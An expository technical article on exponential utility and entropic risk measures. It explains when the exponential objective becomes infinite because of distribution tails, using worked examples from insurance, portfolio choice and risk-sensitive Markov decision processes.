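# When exponential-utility and risk-sensitive objectives become infinite: tails, risk parameters and learned agents

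## Exponential utility and the risk parameter

Exponential utility is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. The agent applies an exponential function to each possible outcome, averages the results weighted by probability, and picks the option with the better average. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers use the rule partly because a single number, the risk parameter, sets how strongly extreme outcomes count, and partly because the calculations stay manageable over long sequences of decisions. But exponentials grow so fast that the average is infinite if extreme outcomes are not rare enough, and the agent can then no longer use it to compare options.

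Exponential utility belongs to the wider framework of expected utility, which Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, trace to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Let $X$ be the random total reward of a gamble or of a policy, which is a rule (possibly random) that maps an agent's situation to its actions. A utility function $u$ assigns each outcome a number, and the agent picks the option with the largest $E[u(X)]$, where $E$ is the probability-weighted average. If $u$ is a straight line, only the mean of $X$ matters and the agent is risk-neutral. If $u$ bends downwards, the agent is risk-averse. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the standard example: a 5% chance of 1,000 has the same mean as a sure 50, but most people take the sure 50.

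The exponential member of this family is $u(x) = -\exp(-ax)$, where $a$ is a positive number, the risk parameter. Expected utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to translate them back into rewards by asking which sure reward $v$ the agent would find exactly as good as $X$. Solving $-\exp(-av) = -E[\exp(-aX)]$ for $v$ gives the risk-averse value:

$$v = -\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(-aX)].$$

Economists call $v$ a certainty equivalent. The same construction with $u(x) = \exp(ax)$, which bends upwards, gives the risk-seeking value $\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(aX)]$. Control engineers often work with a loss $L = -X$ instead of a reward. The negative of the risk-averse value is then $\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(aL)]$, which the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) call the effective cost.

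### One gamble, three risk parameters

Take a coin flip that pays 0 or 100. Its mean is 50 and its variance is 2,500.

| $a$ | Risk-averse value | Mean − ($a$/2)·variance | Risk-seeking value | Mean + ($a$/2)·variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48.75 | 48.75 | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| 0.01 | 37.99 | 37.50 | 62.01 | 62.50 |
| 0.1 | 6.93 | −75.00 | 93.07 | 175.00 |

At $a = 0.001$ the agent is close to risk-neutral. At $a = 0.1$ the risk-averse agent would accept a sure 7 in place of the gamble, and the risk-seeking agent would turn down a sure 93 to keep it.

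As $a$ grows, the risk-averse value tends to the worst outcome and the risk-seeking value tends to the best. Suppose the worst outcome is $m$ and it occurs with probability $p$. Then $E[\exp(-aX)]$ is at least $p\exp(-am)$ and at most $\exp(-am)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-a$ puts the risk-averse value between $m$ and $m + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{1}{p}$, and this range shrinks to $m$ as $a$ increases. For the coin flip at $a = 0.1$, the upper end of the range is $10\ln 2 = 6.93$, which already matches the risk-averse value to two decimals. (If no single worst outcome has positive probability, the same argument works with the probability of landing within a small distance of $m$.) The risk-seeking limit follows by symmetry.

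The table's middle and last columns come from an expansion for small $a$. Start with

$$E[\exp(-aX)] \approx 1 - aE[X] + \tfrac{a^2}{2}E[X^2].$$

Since $\ln(1+y) \approx y - y^2/2$, the logarithm is roughly $-aE[X] + \frac{a^2}{2}(E[X^2] - E[X]^2)$, and the bracket is the variance. Dividing by $-a$ leaves

$$-\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(-aX)] \approx E[X] - \frac{a}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

As $a$ goes to zero only the mean survives. For the risk-seeking value the variance term changes sign.

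People often explain exponential utility as "mean minus a penalty on variance", which is a fair approximation for small $a$. But it can fail badly. In the bottom row, it values a gamble that can never pay less than 0 at −75. Wang and Chapman write that they had seen no paper that formally quantifies the error for an autonomous system, and that in their own earlier experiments a more risk-averse setting did not reliably reduce the variance. More important for what follows, the mean and variance of an outcome can both be finite while $E[\exp(-aX)]$ is infinite, so the approximation can give a finite value when the exponential objective is infinite.

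The risk parameter also has units of one over reward, so a value of $a$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If every outcome is multiplied by $c$, the risk-averse value becomes $c$ times the original gamble's value at parameter $ca$. An agent with $a = 0.01$ therefore values a coin flip for 0 or 1,000 at ten times the table's bottom entry, which is about 69, rather than at ten times 37.99. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a practical nuisance in finance, where a change of currency rescales every outcome. They add that reinforcement-learning researchers typically normalise rewards, which reduces the problem.

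### Why the exponential form

Adding a constant to every outcome does not change the choices of an agent with exponential utility. If the constant is $c$, then $E[\exp(-a(X+c))] = \exp(-ac)\,E[\exp(-aX)]$, so the risk-averse value of every option rises by exactly $c$. The agent therefore makes the same decision about a gamble at any level of wealth, whereas an agent with logarithmic utility might refuse it when poor and accept it when rich. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) reports that essentially only linear and exponential utilities have this property. The usual local measure of risk aversion, $-u''(x)/u'(x)$, is also independent of wealth for $-\exp(-ax)$, since it equals $a$ everywhere.

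Whether real decision makers are like this is doubtful, and Wang and Chapman warn that the exponential may not match a given user's preferences. Its appeal in sequential problems is largely computational. Suppose the agent collects a reward $r$ now and lands in a random state $s$, from which the rest of the task has risk-averse value $V(s)$. Because the exponential turns sums into products, the value of the whole task is

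$$-\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(-a(r + V(s)))].$$

The agent can therefore work backwards from the end, replacing each future gamble with a single number. For example, with $a = 0.01$, a fair coin might lead either to the 0-or-100 gamble or to a sure 40. The gamble is worth 37.99, so the coin flip is an even chance of 37.99 or 40, which is worth 38.99. Computing the value directly from the three final outcomes also gives 38.99. Given a choice between the gamble and the sure 40, the agent would take the 40 regardless of its earlier earnings, so it doesn't need to keep track of them.

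Most other risk-averse objectives lack this shortcut. In simulations by Wang and Chapman's group, optimising a stormwater system over 48 time steps took 10 minutes under exponential utility and 136 hours under conditional value-at-risk (the average over a chosen fraction of the worst cases), both on 30 cores. The group had not tuned the code for speed, but tuning would explain little of a gap this large.

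A theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) explains why nobody has found an equally convenient substitute. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) summarises it, the exponential construction and the plain mean are the only "relevant" risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes and obey the tower property. "Relevant" is a mild technical condition, roughly that a possible loss always counts for something. The tower property, which the coin example used, means that valuing the future first and then the present gives the same answer as valuing everything at once. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) includes a proof of the theorem's two-period version.

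*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) introduced the objective to the study of decision processes. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper used backward recursion for tasks of fixed length, and for tasks without end it gave a procedure that finds the fixed policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) extended the objective to the control of linear systems with added noise, using the exponential of a quadratic cost. The best controller is still linear, but unlike the ordinary risk-neutral controller, it depends on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson also showed that the controllers match the solutions of certain two-player games, an early sign that exponential utility has an equivalent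 form in terms of an adversary, or of relative entropy.

Discounting complicates the recursion because it changes the risk parameter at each step. If a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\beta^k$, with $\beta$ below 1, the agent faces the same kind of problem at the next step with risk parameter $a\beta$, then $a\beta^2$, and so on. It therefore becomes less and less risk-sensitive about later steps. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, credit Jaquette with noting this and that the best policy may therefore have to change over time, even when the environment does not. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid the difficulty by looking only for the best policy that stays fixed over time.

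### Sign conventions

Any two papers on this subject will probably use different sign conventions. Some maximise rewards and others minimise costs, some allow a negative risk parameter, and a few include a factor of two. The term "entropic risk measure" also has more than one meaning. In finance it usually means the effective cost, as in *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use it for the risk-averse value and note that this departs from custom. In the table, $Z$ and $C$ are costs and so correspond to $L$.

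| Source | Formula | Risk-averse when | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | $-\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E[e^{-\gamma X}]$, maximise | $\gamma > 0$ | $a = \gamma$ |
| *Dynamic risk measures* | $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E[e^{-\gamma X}]$, smaller is better | $\gamma > 0$ | $a = \gamma$ |
| *Risk Sensitive Utility* | $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E[e^{\theta Z}]$, minimise | $\theta > 0$ | $a = \theta$ |
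| Wang and Chapman | $-\frac{2}{\theta}\ln E[e^{-\theta Z/2}]$, minimise | $\theta < 0$ | $a = -\theta/2$ |
| Marthe and colleagues | $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E[e^{\beta X}]$, maximise | $\beta < 0$ | $a = -\beta$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\mathrm{sgn}(\gamma)\,E[e^{\gamma C}]$, minimise | $\gamma > 0$ | $a = \gamma$ |

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues label positive $\gamma$ "risk-seeking", but an agent that minimises $E[e^{\gamma C}]$ with positive $\gamma$ is risk-averse, because it puts extra weight on large costs. It is safer to check which outcomes the exponential magnifies than to rely on the label. From here on, $a$ is always positive, and the words "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" indicate the direction.

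### Which tail matters

Both values can be written in terms of the moment-generating function $M(t) = E[\exp(tX)]$. The risk-averse value is $-\frac{1}{a}\ln M(-a)$ and the risk-seeking value is $\frac{1}{a}\ln M(a)$. The function equals 1 at $t = 0$ but may be infinite elsewhere, sometimes on only one side of zero.

The expectation $E[\exp(-aX)]$ is the sum of a part from outcomes at or above zero and a part from outcomes below zero. The first part is at most 1, however large the rewards, because $\exp(-aX)$ is never more than 1 there. So only the lower tail, the probabilities of very bad outcomes, can make the expectation infinite. Good outcomes still affect the risk-averse value, but with sharply diminishing returns. At $a = 0.01$, a coin flip between 0 and a prize of any size is never worth more than $100\ln 2$, about 69.3. For the risk-seeking value the roles of the tails are reversed,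 and only the upper tail can make the expectation infinite.

Bernoulli's St. Petersburg gamble illustrates the asymmetry. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its mean is infinite, but a risk-averse agent with $a = 0.01$ values it at about 7.0. The risk-seeking value is infinite for every positive $a$. If the payments are losses instead, the risk-averse value is minus infinity.

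Much of the theory rules out this problem by assumption. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define the certainty equivalent for bounded outcomes. Marthe and colleagues keep each reward between −1 and 1 over a fixed number of steps. Zhang and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor, which together bound the total cost. Under any of these conditions, the exponential expectation is finite for every $a$. The total cost has no such bound when Gaussian noise enters a quadratic cost or when a task can run for any number of steps. In these cases, the expectation may be finite for small $a$ and infinite for large $a$. The critical risk parameter $a^*$ is the supremum of the values of $a$ at which the expectation is finite. It depends on how fast the probability of extreme outcomes falls compared with how fast the exponential grows.

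## Which distributions allow which risk parameters

An integral shows how rare large losses must be for a risk-averse agent's expectation $E[\exp(aL)]$ to be finite. For a non-negative loss, $\exp(aL) = 1 + \int_0^L a\exp(ax)\,dx$, and each level $x$ counts towards this integral only if $L$ exceeds it. Averaging over $L$ therefore gives

$$E[\exp(aL)] = 1 + a\int_0^\infty \exp(ax)\,P(L > x)\,dx.$$

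If $L$ can be negative, the leading 1 becomes a number between 0 and 1 and nothing else changes.

The integrand is a growing exponential, $\exp(ax)$, times a shrinking probability, $P(L>x)$. If $P(L>x)$ falls like $\exp(-cx)$, the product behaves like $\exp((a-c)x)$. The integral is then finite when the risk parameter $a$ is below the critical value $c$ and infinite when $a$ is above it.

Most tails are not exactly exponential, but the same idea works. Define the decay rate at $x$ as $-\ln P(L>x)/x$, which is the $c$ that would make $\exp(-cx)$ equal to the actual probability. Then

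$$a^* = \liminf_{x\to\infty} \frac{-\ln P(L > x)}{x}.$$

The lower limit, $r$, is the largest number that the decay rate eventually stays above, allowing for an arbitrarily small margin. To see why the formula holds, first suppose $a$ is below $r$, and pick a $b$ between them. Beyond some point the decay rate stays above $b$, so the integrand is at most $\exp(-(b-a)x)$ and the integral converges. Now suppose $a$ is above $r$, and pick a $b$ between $r$ and $a$. Then $P(L>x)$ is at least $\exp(-bx)$ for arbitrarily large $x$. Since $\exp(aL)$ is more than $\exp(ax)$ whenever $L$ exceeds $x$, the expectation is at least $\exp((a-b)x)$ for each of these $x$. This bound grows without limit as $x$ increases, so the expectation is infinite.

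Beare and Toda (2017), in *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, give the same formula for a non-zero $a^*$ and trace it to work by Widder in 1941. They also note that the parameters with a finite expectation form an interval. For positive parameters, this follows because $\exp(bL)$ is never more than $1 + \exp(aL)$ when $0 < b < a$, so if the expectation is infinite at $b$, it is also infinite at every larger $a$.

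The lower limit is needed because the ordinary limit may not exist. In *Application of Tauberian Theorem to the Exponential Decay of the Tail Probability*, Nakagawa constructs a tail whose probability drops suddenly at certain, increasingly distant points and falls at a fixed exponential rate between them. In one version the underlying rate is 1 and the drops come at 1, 3, 11, 2,059 and so on. The decay rate jumps to about 1.69 at each drop and drifts back towards 1 before the next. For an agent with $a = 1.5$, the expectation is infinite because $a^*$ is 1, although the decay rate just after a drop might suggest a finite value. Nakagawa calls the example "in a sense pathological" and proves that the ordinary limit exists whenever the moment-generating function has a pole at $a^*$ (roughly, it grows without bound there like a whole-number power of $1/(a^*-a)$).

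For the risk-seeking value, the same formula holds with $X$ in place of $L$.

### Three kinds of tail

Distributions fall into three classes according to $a^*$: the expectation is finite at every $a$, only up to some positive threshold, or at no positive $a$. Functions of a standard normal variable $N$ give an example of each. The probability that $N$ exceeds $x$ falls roughly like $\exp(-x^2/2)$, so if the loss is $N$ itself, the decay rate grows without bound and $a^*$ is infinite. If the loss is $N^2$, it exceeds $x$ when $|N|$ exceeds $\sqrt{x}$, which has probability roughly $\exp(-x/2)$, so $a^* = 1/2$. If the loss is the lognormal variable $\exp(N)$, it exceeds $x$ when $N$ exceeds $\ln x$. The decay rate is then roughly $(\ln x)^2/(2x)$, which tends to zero, so $a^* = 0$. Quadratic costs in control problems behave like $N^2$ when the noise is Gaussian, so their expectation can be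 infinite if $a$ is too large.

Power-law tails also give $a^* = 0$. For a Pareto loss, $P(L>x)$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$, so the decay rate is close to $\alpha\ln x/x$ and tends to zero however large $\alpha$ is. A Pareto loss with $\alpha = 100$ has finite moments up to order 99, but its exponential expectation is infinite at every positive $a$. Student's $t$ has a power-law tail in both directions, so its exponential expectation is infinite for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents.

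Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024) collect most of the formulas below in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, where they needed them to compute a related risk measure. The geometric row comes from Beare and Toda. The effective cost is the logarithm of the second column, divided by $a$.

| Loss $L$ | $E[\exp(aL)]$ for $a$ below $a^*$ | $a^*$ | Expectation at $a^*$ |
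|---|---|---|---|
| Never above $m$ | at most $e^{am}$ | infinite | – |
| Normal, mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ | $e^{a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2}$ | infinite | – |
| Poisson, mean $\lambda$ | $e^{\lambda(e^a - 1)}$ | infinite | – |
| Geometric, mean $1/p$ | $\frac{pe^a}{1-(1-p)e^a}$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ | infinite |
| Exponential, mean $1/c$ | $\frac{c}{c-a}$ | $c$ | infinite |
| Gamma, shape $k$, scale $\theta$ | $(1-\theta a)^{-k}$ | $1/\theta$ | infinite |
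| Squared standard normal | $(1-2a)^{-1/2}$ | $1/2$ | infinite |
| Laplace, mean $\mu$, scale $b$ | $\frac{e^{a\mu}}{1-a^2b^2}$ | $1/b$ | infinite |
| Inverse Gaussian, mean $\mu$, shape $\lambda$ | $e^{(\lambda/\mu)(1-\sqrt{1-2\mu^2a/\lambda})}$ | $\lambda/(2\mu^2)$ | finite |
| Normal inverse Gaussian, parameters $\alpha,\beta,\mu,\delta$ | $e^{\mu a+\delta\sqrt{\alpha^2-\beta^2}-\delta\sqrt{\alpha^2-(\beta+a)^2}}$ | $\alpha-\beta$ | finite |
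| Lognormal, Pareto, Student's $t$ | none | 0 | – |

An infinite $a^*$ guarantees only that the objective is defined, and its value can still be unreasonably large. For example, a Poisson loss with mean 1 has an effective cost of $(e^a - 1)/a$, which is 1.72 at $a=1$, 29.5 at $a=5$ and about 2,200 at $a=10$. The probability that this loss exceeds 20 is less than 1 in $10^{20}$, but an agent with $a=10$ would accept a guaranteed loss of up to 2,200 instead.

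The critical parameter also does not depend on how likely the dangerous part of a distribution is. Suppose a loss is bounded except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it comes from an exponential distribution with $c = 0.1$. The tail probability is then $10^{-9}\exp(-0.1x)$ for large $x$. The factor $10^{-9}$ adds about $20.7/x$ to the decay rate, which vanishes as $x$ grows, so $a^* = 0.1$. In general, $a^*$ for a mixture is the smallest of the components' critical parameters, whatever their weights.

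When losses are independent, the expected exponential of their sum is the product of their separate expected exponentials, so it is finite only at risk parameters where each of those is finite. Insurers often model a year's claims as a Poisson number of independent claims. If a single claim has expected exponential $M(a)$ and the average number of claims is $\lambda$, Mishura and colleagues give the expected exponential of the total as $\exp(\lambda(M(a)-1))$. The total therefore has a finite value at the same risk parameters as a single claim.

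A variable $L$ with an exponential-rate tail is the logarithm of a variable with a power-law tail. If $P(L>x)$ falls like $\exp(-cx)$, then $Y = \exp(L)$ has a tail that falls like $y^{-c}$, and $E[\exp(aL)]$ is the $a$-th moment of $Y$. Beare and Toda estimate a power-law exponent of about 1.3 for the populations of Japanese municipalities, using census data from 1970 to 2010. If the tail continued in this way indefinitely, the logarithm of population would have $a^*$ of about 1.3. The exponential expectation would then be finite at $a=1$, where it is the mean population, and infinite at $a=2$, where it is the mean squared population.

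### "Heavy-tailed" has several meanings

From here on, a heavy tail means one with $a^* = 0$, a common but not universal definition. Some authors reserve the term for distributions with at least one infinite moment, or with infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal. Others apply it to any distribution with a heavier tail than the normal, including the exponential and the gamma. Mishura and colleagues say the normal inverse Gaussian family includes heavy-tailed distributions, although their formula gives these distributions a finite exponential expectation for small enough $a$.

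"Sub-exponential" has two nearly opposite meanings. Lecture notes from NYU Stern use it for a class that includes the Pareto and the lognormal, in which every distribution has an infinite exponential expectation at every positive parameter. But *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) lists sub-exponential variables separately from heavy-tailed ones in its review of bounds on estimation error. In that literature, the word means that the tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, so $a^*$ is positive. The condition on the moment-generating function is therefore a more reliable guide than the word "sub-exponential" to whether exponential utility is usable.

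### A gamma loss, step by step

Sadana and colleagues use an insurance example that shows how the effective cost behaves on the way to infinity. An insurer with exponential utility takes on a loss that has a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24. The lowest premium it would accept is the effective cost of the loss, which by the formula in the table is

$$-\frac{10}{a}\ln(1-0.24a).$$

The mean loss is $10 \times 0.24 = 2.4$ and the variance is $10 \times 0.24^2 = 0.576$. The critical parameter is $1/0.24$, or about 4.17.

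| $a$ | Effective cost | Mean + ($a$/2)·variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 3.55 |
| 4.1 | 10.09 | 3.58 |
| 4.16 | 15.48 | 3.60 |
| 5 | infinite | 3.84 |

At $a=5$ no premium is high enough for the insurer, while the mean-variance approximation suggests that 3.84 would do.

The effective cost grows without bound as $a$ approaches $a^*$, but it grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the expectation. Each time the gap between $a$ and $a^*$ shrinks by a factor of ten, the effective cost rises by only about 5.5. Its value of 15.48 at $a = 4.16$ gives little reason to suspect that it is infinite at $a = 4.17$.

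To see which losses the effective cost depends on, we can weight each possible loss by its contribution to $E[\exp(aL)]$. The weighted distribution is also a gamma distribution with shape 10, but its scale is $0.24/(1-0.24a)$. Its mean is 4.6 at $a=2$ and 60 at $a=4$. A loss of 4.6 or more has a probability of about 0.8%, so a few hundred observations will probably include some. A loss of 60 or more has a probability of about $10^{-93}$. The effective cost of 8.05 at $a=4$ is correct for this distribution, but it depends on a part of the tail that no data could confirm. Sadana and colleagues study how badly sample averages perform for this loss, and they go no higher than $a=2$.

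### Why the mean and variance give no warning

Let $L = \exp(N)$ with $N$ standard normal. This lognormal loss has mean 1.65, variance 4.67 and $a^* = 0$. Among losses with the same mean and variance, a gamma loss has $a^* = 0.35$ and a normal loss has an infinite $a^*$.

More moments would not help, since they are all finite: the $k$-th moment is $\exp(k^2/2)$. To see how the exponential expectation manages to be infinite anyway, expand the exponential as a power series and average each term:

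$$E[\exp(aL)] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{a^k}{k!}\exp(k^2/2).$$

All the terms are positive, so we can average them one at a time. At $a = 0.01$, they shrink from 0.016 at $k=1$ to about 0.00000009 at $k=7$, and stopping there gives an effective cost of 1.673, almost the same as the 1.672 from the mean-variance approximation. But $\exp(k^2/2)$ eventually outgrows $k!/a^k$ for every $a > 0$, so the series diverges. A smaller $a$ only delays the growth. At $a = 0.01$, the terms reach about 8 at $k=13$ and over 4,000 at $k=14$.

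The losses that make the objective infinite are very rare. At $a=0.01$, the product $\exp(ax)P(L>x)$ does not rise back above 1 until $x$ is about 3,700, and a loss that large has a probability of around 1 in $10^{16}$. So an agent could observe $L$ for a lifetime and find that the finite approximation of 1.673 describes its experience well. The objective as written is still infinite, though whether the agent should care about that is a fair question.

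A small change in the shape of a Weibull distribution can move $a^*$ from 1 to 0. In its simplest form, $P(L>x) = \exp(-x^k)$ with shape $k>0$, so the decay rate is $x^{k-1}$. At $k=1$ the distribution is exponential and $a^*=1$. For any $k$ below 1, every moment is still finite (NYU Stern notes), but the decay rate tends to zero as $x$ grows, so $a^*=0$. With $k=0.99$, the decay rate is still 0.93 at $x=1{,}000$, and the probability of exceeding 1,000 is about $\exp(-933)$. No experiment could distinguish such a loss from one with an exponential-rate tail, so a claim about $a^*$ is always partly an assumption about losses that nobody has seen.

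### At the critical parameter itself

When $a$ is exactly $a^*$, the exponentials cancel, and whether the expectation is finite depends on the slower-varying factor that remains, which the formula for $a^*$ doesn't capture. The gamma density is proportional to $x^{k-1}\exp(-x/\theta)$. Multiplying by $\exp(x/\theta)$ leaves $x^{k-1}$, whose integral is infinite for every positive $k$, so the expectation is infinite at $a^*$ as well as above it.

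The inverse Gaussian behaves differently. With both parameters equal to 1, its mean and variance are both 1 and its critical parameter is 0.5. For $a$ below 0.5 the effective cost is

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2a}}{a},$$

which is 1.38 at $a=0.4$, 1.75 at $a=0.49$ and 1.91 at $a=0.499$. At $a=0.5$ the exponentials in the density cancel and leave a factor that falls like $x^{-3/2}$, which has a finite integral. The expectation is $e$ and the effective cost is 2. Just above 0.5 it is infinite. So whereas the gamma loss at least becomes very expensive before its value is infinite, this one goes from twice its mean to infinity in a single step. The same holds for any inverse Gaussian loss, since the effective cost at $a^*$ is always exactly twice the mean. A numerical search over $a$ that watches for large values would see nothing unusual until it had already gone too far.

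### The same outcome can be safe for one agent and not another

If the lognormal variable is instead a reward, its long tail consists of good outcomes, as in the St. Petersburg gamble. The risk-averse value is therefore finite and the risk-seeking value infinite at every $a$. At $a=1$ the risk-averse value is about 0.96, compared with a mean of 1.65.

Distributions with two exponential-rate tails can have a different critical parameter on each side. For a normal inverse Gaussian variable with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$, the moment-generating function is finite from $-1$ to $3$. If this variable is a loss, a risk-averse agent can use any $a$ up to $3$, and a risk-seeking agent any $a$ up to $1$. If it is a reward, the risk-averse limit is $1$ and the risk-seeking limit is $3$.

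### Raising the stakes

Multiplying a loss $L$ by a positive number $s$ divides its critical parameter $a^*$ by $s$, because $sL$ exceeds $x$ when $L$ exceeds $x/s$, which divides the tail's decay rate by $s$. If $a^*$ is finite and positive, an agent with risk parameter $a$ therefore gets a finite value only for $s$ up to $a^*/a$.

For an insurer with $a=1$ and the same gamma loss $L$, one policy has an effective cost of 2.74. If four policies all suffer the same loss together, the total is $4L$ and its effective cost is 32.2. With five such policies it is infinite. If the five losses are independent, their total is a gamma loss with shape 50 and the original scale, so $a^*$ is still 4.17 and the effective cost is $5 \times 2.74 = 13.7$. Sadana and colleagues mention that correlated risks such as floods and earthquakes limit how much cover commercial insurers are willing to offer. Exponential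 utility produces an extreme form of this effect, in which no premium is enough once the number of perfectly correlated policies exceeds a definite limit.

Some dependence on the size of the stakes is arguably desirable. Under conditional value-at-risk, doubling a position doubles its risk, so a position that is acceptable because its risk is zero or less remains acceptable at any size, even if it carries a chance of ruin. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, argue that a good measure should reject any position that can lose money once it is scaled up far enough. Exponential utility meets this requirement, because its value per unit of stake tends to the worst outcome as the stake grows. When $a^*$ is finite, it goes further and assigns infinite risk to every stake beyond a fixed size.

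Reducing the stakes is no help against a heavy tail, since zero divided by $s$ is still zero. This matters for portfolios. In a common family of models the variance of an asset's return is itself random. Rásonyi and Sayit (2024), in *Exponential utility maximization in small/large financial markets*, write the return as a constant plus $\gamma Z + \sqrt{Z}N$ (up to scale), where $Z$ is the random variance, $N$ is normal and $\gamma$ controls the skewness. Suppose an agent holds an amount $s$ of one such asset. Averaging over $N$ first turns the exponential expectation into a constant times

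$$E\left[\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{a^2s^2}{2} - as\gamma\right)Z\right)\right],$$

so the utility is finite only if the tail of $Z$ permits the parameter in the inner brackets.

Suppose each unit of an asset gains $\gamma Z + \sqrt{Z}\,\varepsilon$, where $Z$ is the random variance, $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard normal variable and $\gamma$ controls skewness. For an agent with risk aversion $a$ who holds $\theta$ units, expected exponential utility is finite only if $E[e^{sZ}]$ is finite, where $s = a^2\theta^2/2 - a\gamma\theta$. If $Z$ is exponential with mean 1, $s$ must be below 1. Without skewness ($\gamma = 0$), the allowed positions lie between $-\sqrt{2}/a$ and $\sqrt{2}/a$, or about 14 units short or long at $a = 0.1$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and the same $a$, they run from 10 units short to 20 units long, because high variance then tends to come with gains, which protects an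 agent who holds the asset. With several assets, the allowed portfolios fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $1/a$.

If $Z$ is lognormal, the parameter must be zero or less. Without skewness, only $s=0$ satisfies this. In this case, which Rásonyi and Sayit use as an example, every non-zero position has a utility of minus infinity, however small it is and however good the average return, so the agent puts everything into the riskless asset. Skewness can change this result. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $a=0.1$, the formula allows long positions of up to 10 units, and only short positions and larger long ones have infinite disutility.

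The agent may hold a position exactly at the edge of the allowed range if and only if the expectation for $Z$ is finite at its critical value. *Two-fund separation under hyperbolically distributed returns and concave utility functions* (Abudurexiti, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) defines the range this way. The edge is excluded when $Z$ is exponential or gamma and included when $Z$ is lognormal. When the edge is included, the best portfolio can lie on it. In Rásonyi and Sayit's example, the best portfolio is the riskless one, which lies on the edge, and portfolios arbitrarily close to it have a utility of minus infinity.

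## What an infinite value does to a choice between options

Rásonyi and Sayit's investor could avoid an expected utility of minus infinity by holding only the riskless asset. If every portfolio had to include some of the risky asset, all of them would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and an investor with exponential utility would have no reason to prefer one to another. The harm from an infinite value therefore depends on the other options and on what the agent tries to do with the value.

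### Infinite, undefined or without a best option

The expectation of $\exp(-aX)$ always exists if infinity is allowed as a value. Since $\exp(-aX)$ is never negative, contributions from different outcomes cannot cancel, and their total is either finite or infinite. An ordinary mean can be undefined. For a Cauchy variable (Student's $t$ with one degree of freedom), the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, so the mean would be infinity minus infinity. The risk-averse value of the same variable is minus infinity, and the risk-seeking value is plus infinity. Herdegen and colleagues allow their utility measures to equal minus infinity but not plus infinity.

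Arithmetic with infinite values can be indeterminate. Let $L$ be a loss with a Pareto tail, and compare $-L$ with $-L+1$. We could measure how much better the second option is by capping the losses at some level $n$, taking the difference in risk-averse value and letting $n$ grow. The answer depends on which loss we cap, and neither answer is more correct. If we cap $L$ before the agent receives the extra 1, the difference is exactly 1 at every $n$. If we cap the net loss $L-1$, the difference shrinks to zero, because almost all of each expectation then comes from outcomes at the cap, which both options reach with nearly the same probability.

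An infinite $E[\exp(aL)]$ also breaks ratios that divide by it, such as the weights used in the last section, where each possible gamma loss was weighted by its share of that expectation. Every bounded range of losses then has a share of zero, so the shares don't form a probability distribution.

An optimum can also fail to exist when every value is finite. Suppose a risk-seeking agent with $a=0.5$ chooses a stake $s$ below 2 in an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1. The stake is worth $-2\ln(1-s/2)$, which is 1.39 at $s=1$, 5.99 at $s=1.9$ and 15.2 at $s=1.999$. The agent can compare any two stakes, but no stake is best because there is always a larger one below 2 that is worth more.

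### Ties and vetoes

For a risk-averse agent, some odd conclusions follow from three premises:

1. The agent ranks options by risk-averse value and places minus infinity below every finite value.
2. It may face a non-negative loss $H$ for which $E[\exp(aH)]$ is infinite.
3. A lottery over possible options is itself a possible option.

Consider a lottery that brings $H$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Its exponential expectation is $pE[\exp(aH)] + (1-p)$, which is infinite for every positive $p$. The agent therefore treats a one-in-a-million chance of $H$ as being as bad as $H$ for certain. This is still true if the lottery brings a reward of a billion instead of nothing when $H$ does not occur. The agent would accept a sure loss of a billion to avoid either lottery.

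Compensating the agent with 1 for taking on $H$ multiplies the expectation by $\exp(-a)$, which leaves it infinite. The agent is therefore indifferent between $-H$ and $-H+1$, although the second is better in every outcome. It never ranks the better option lower, but it has no reason to choose that option.

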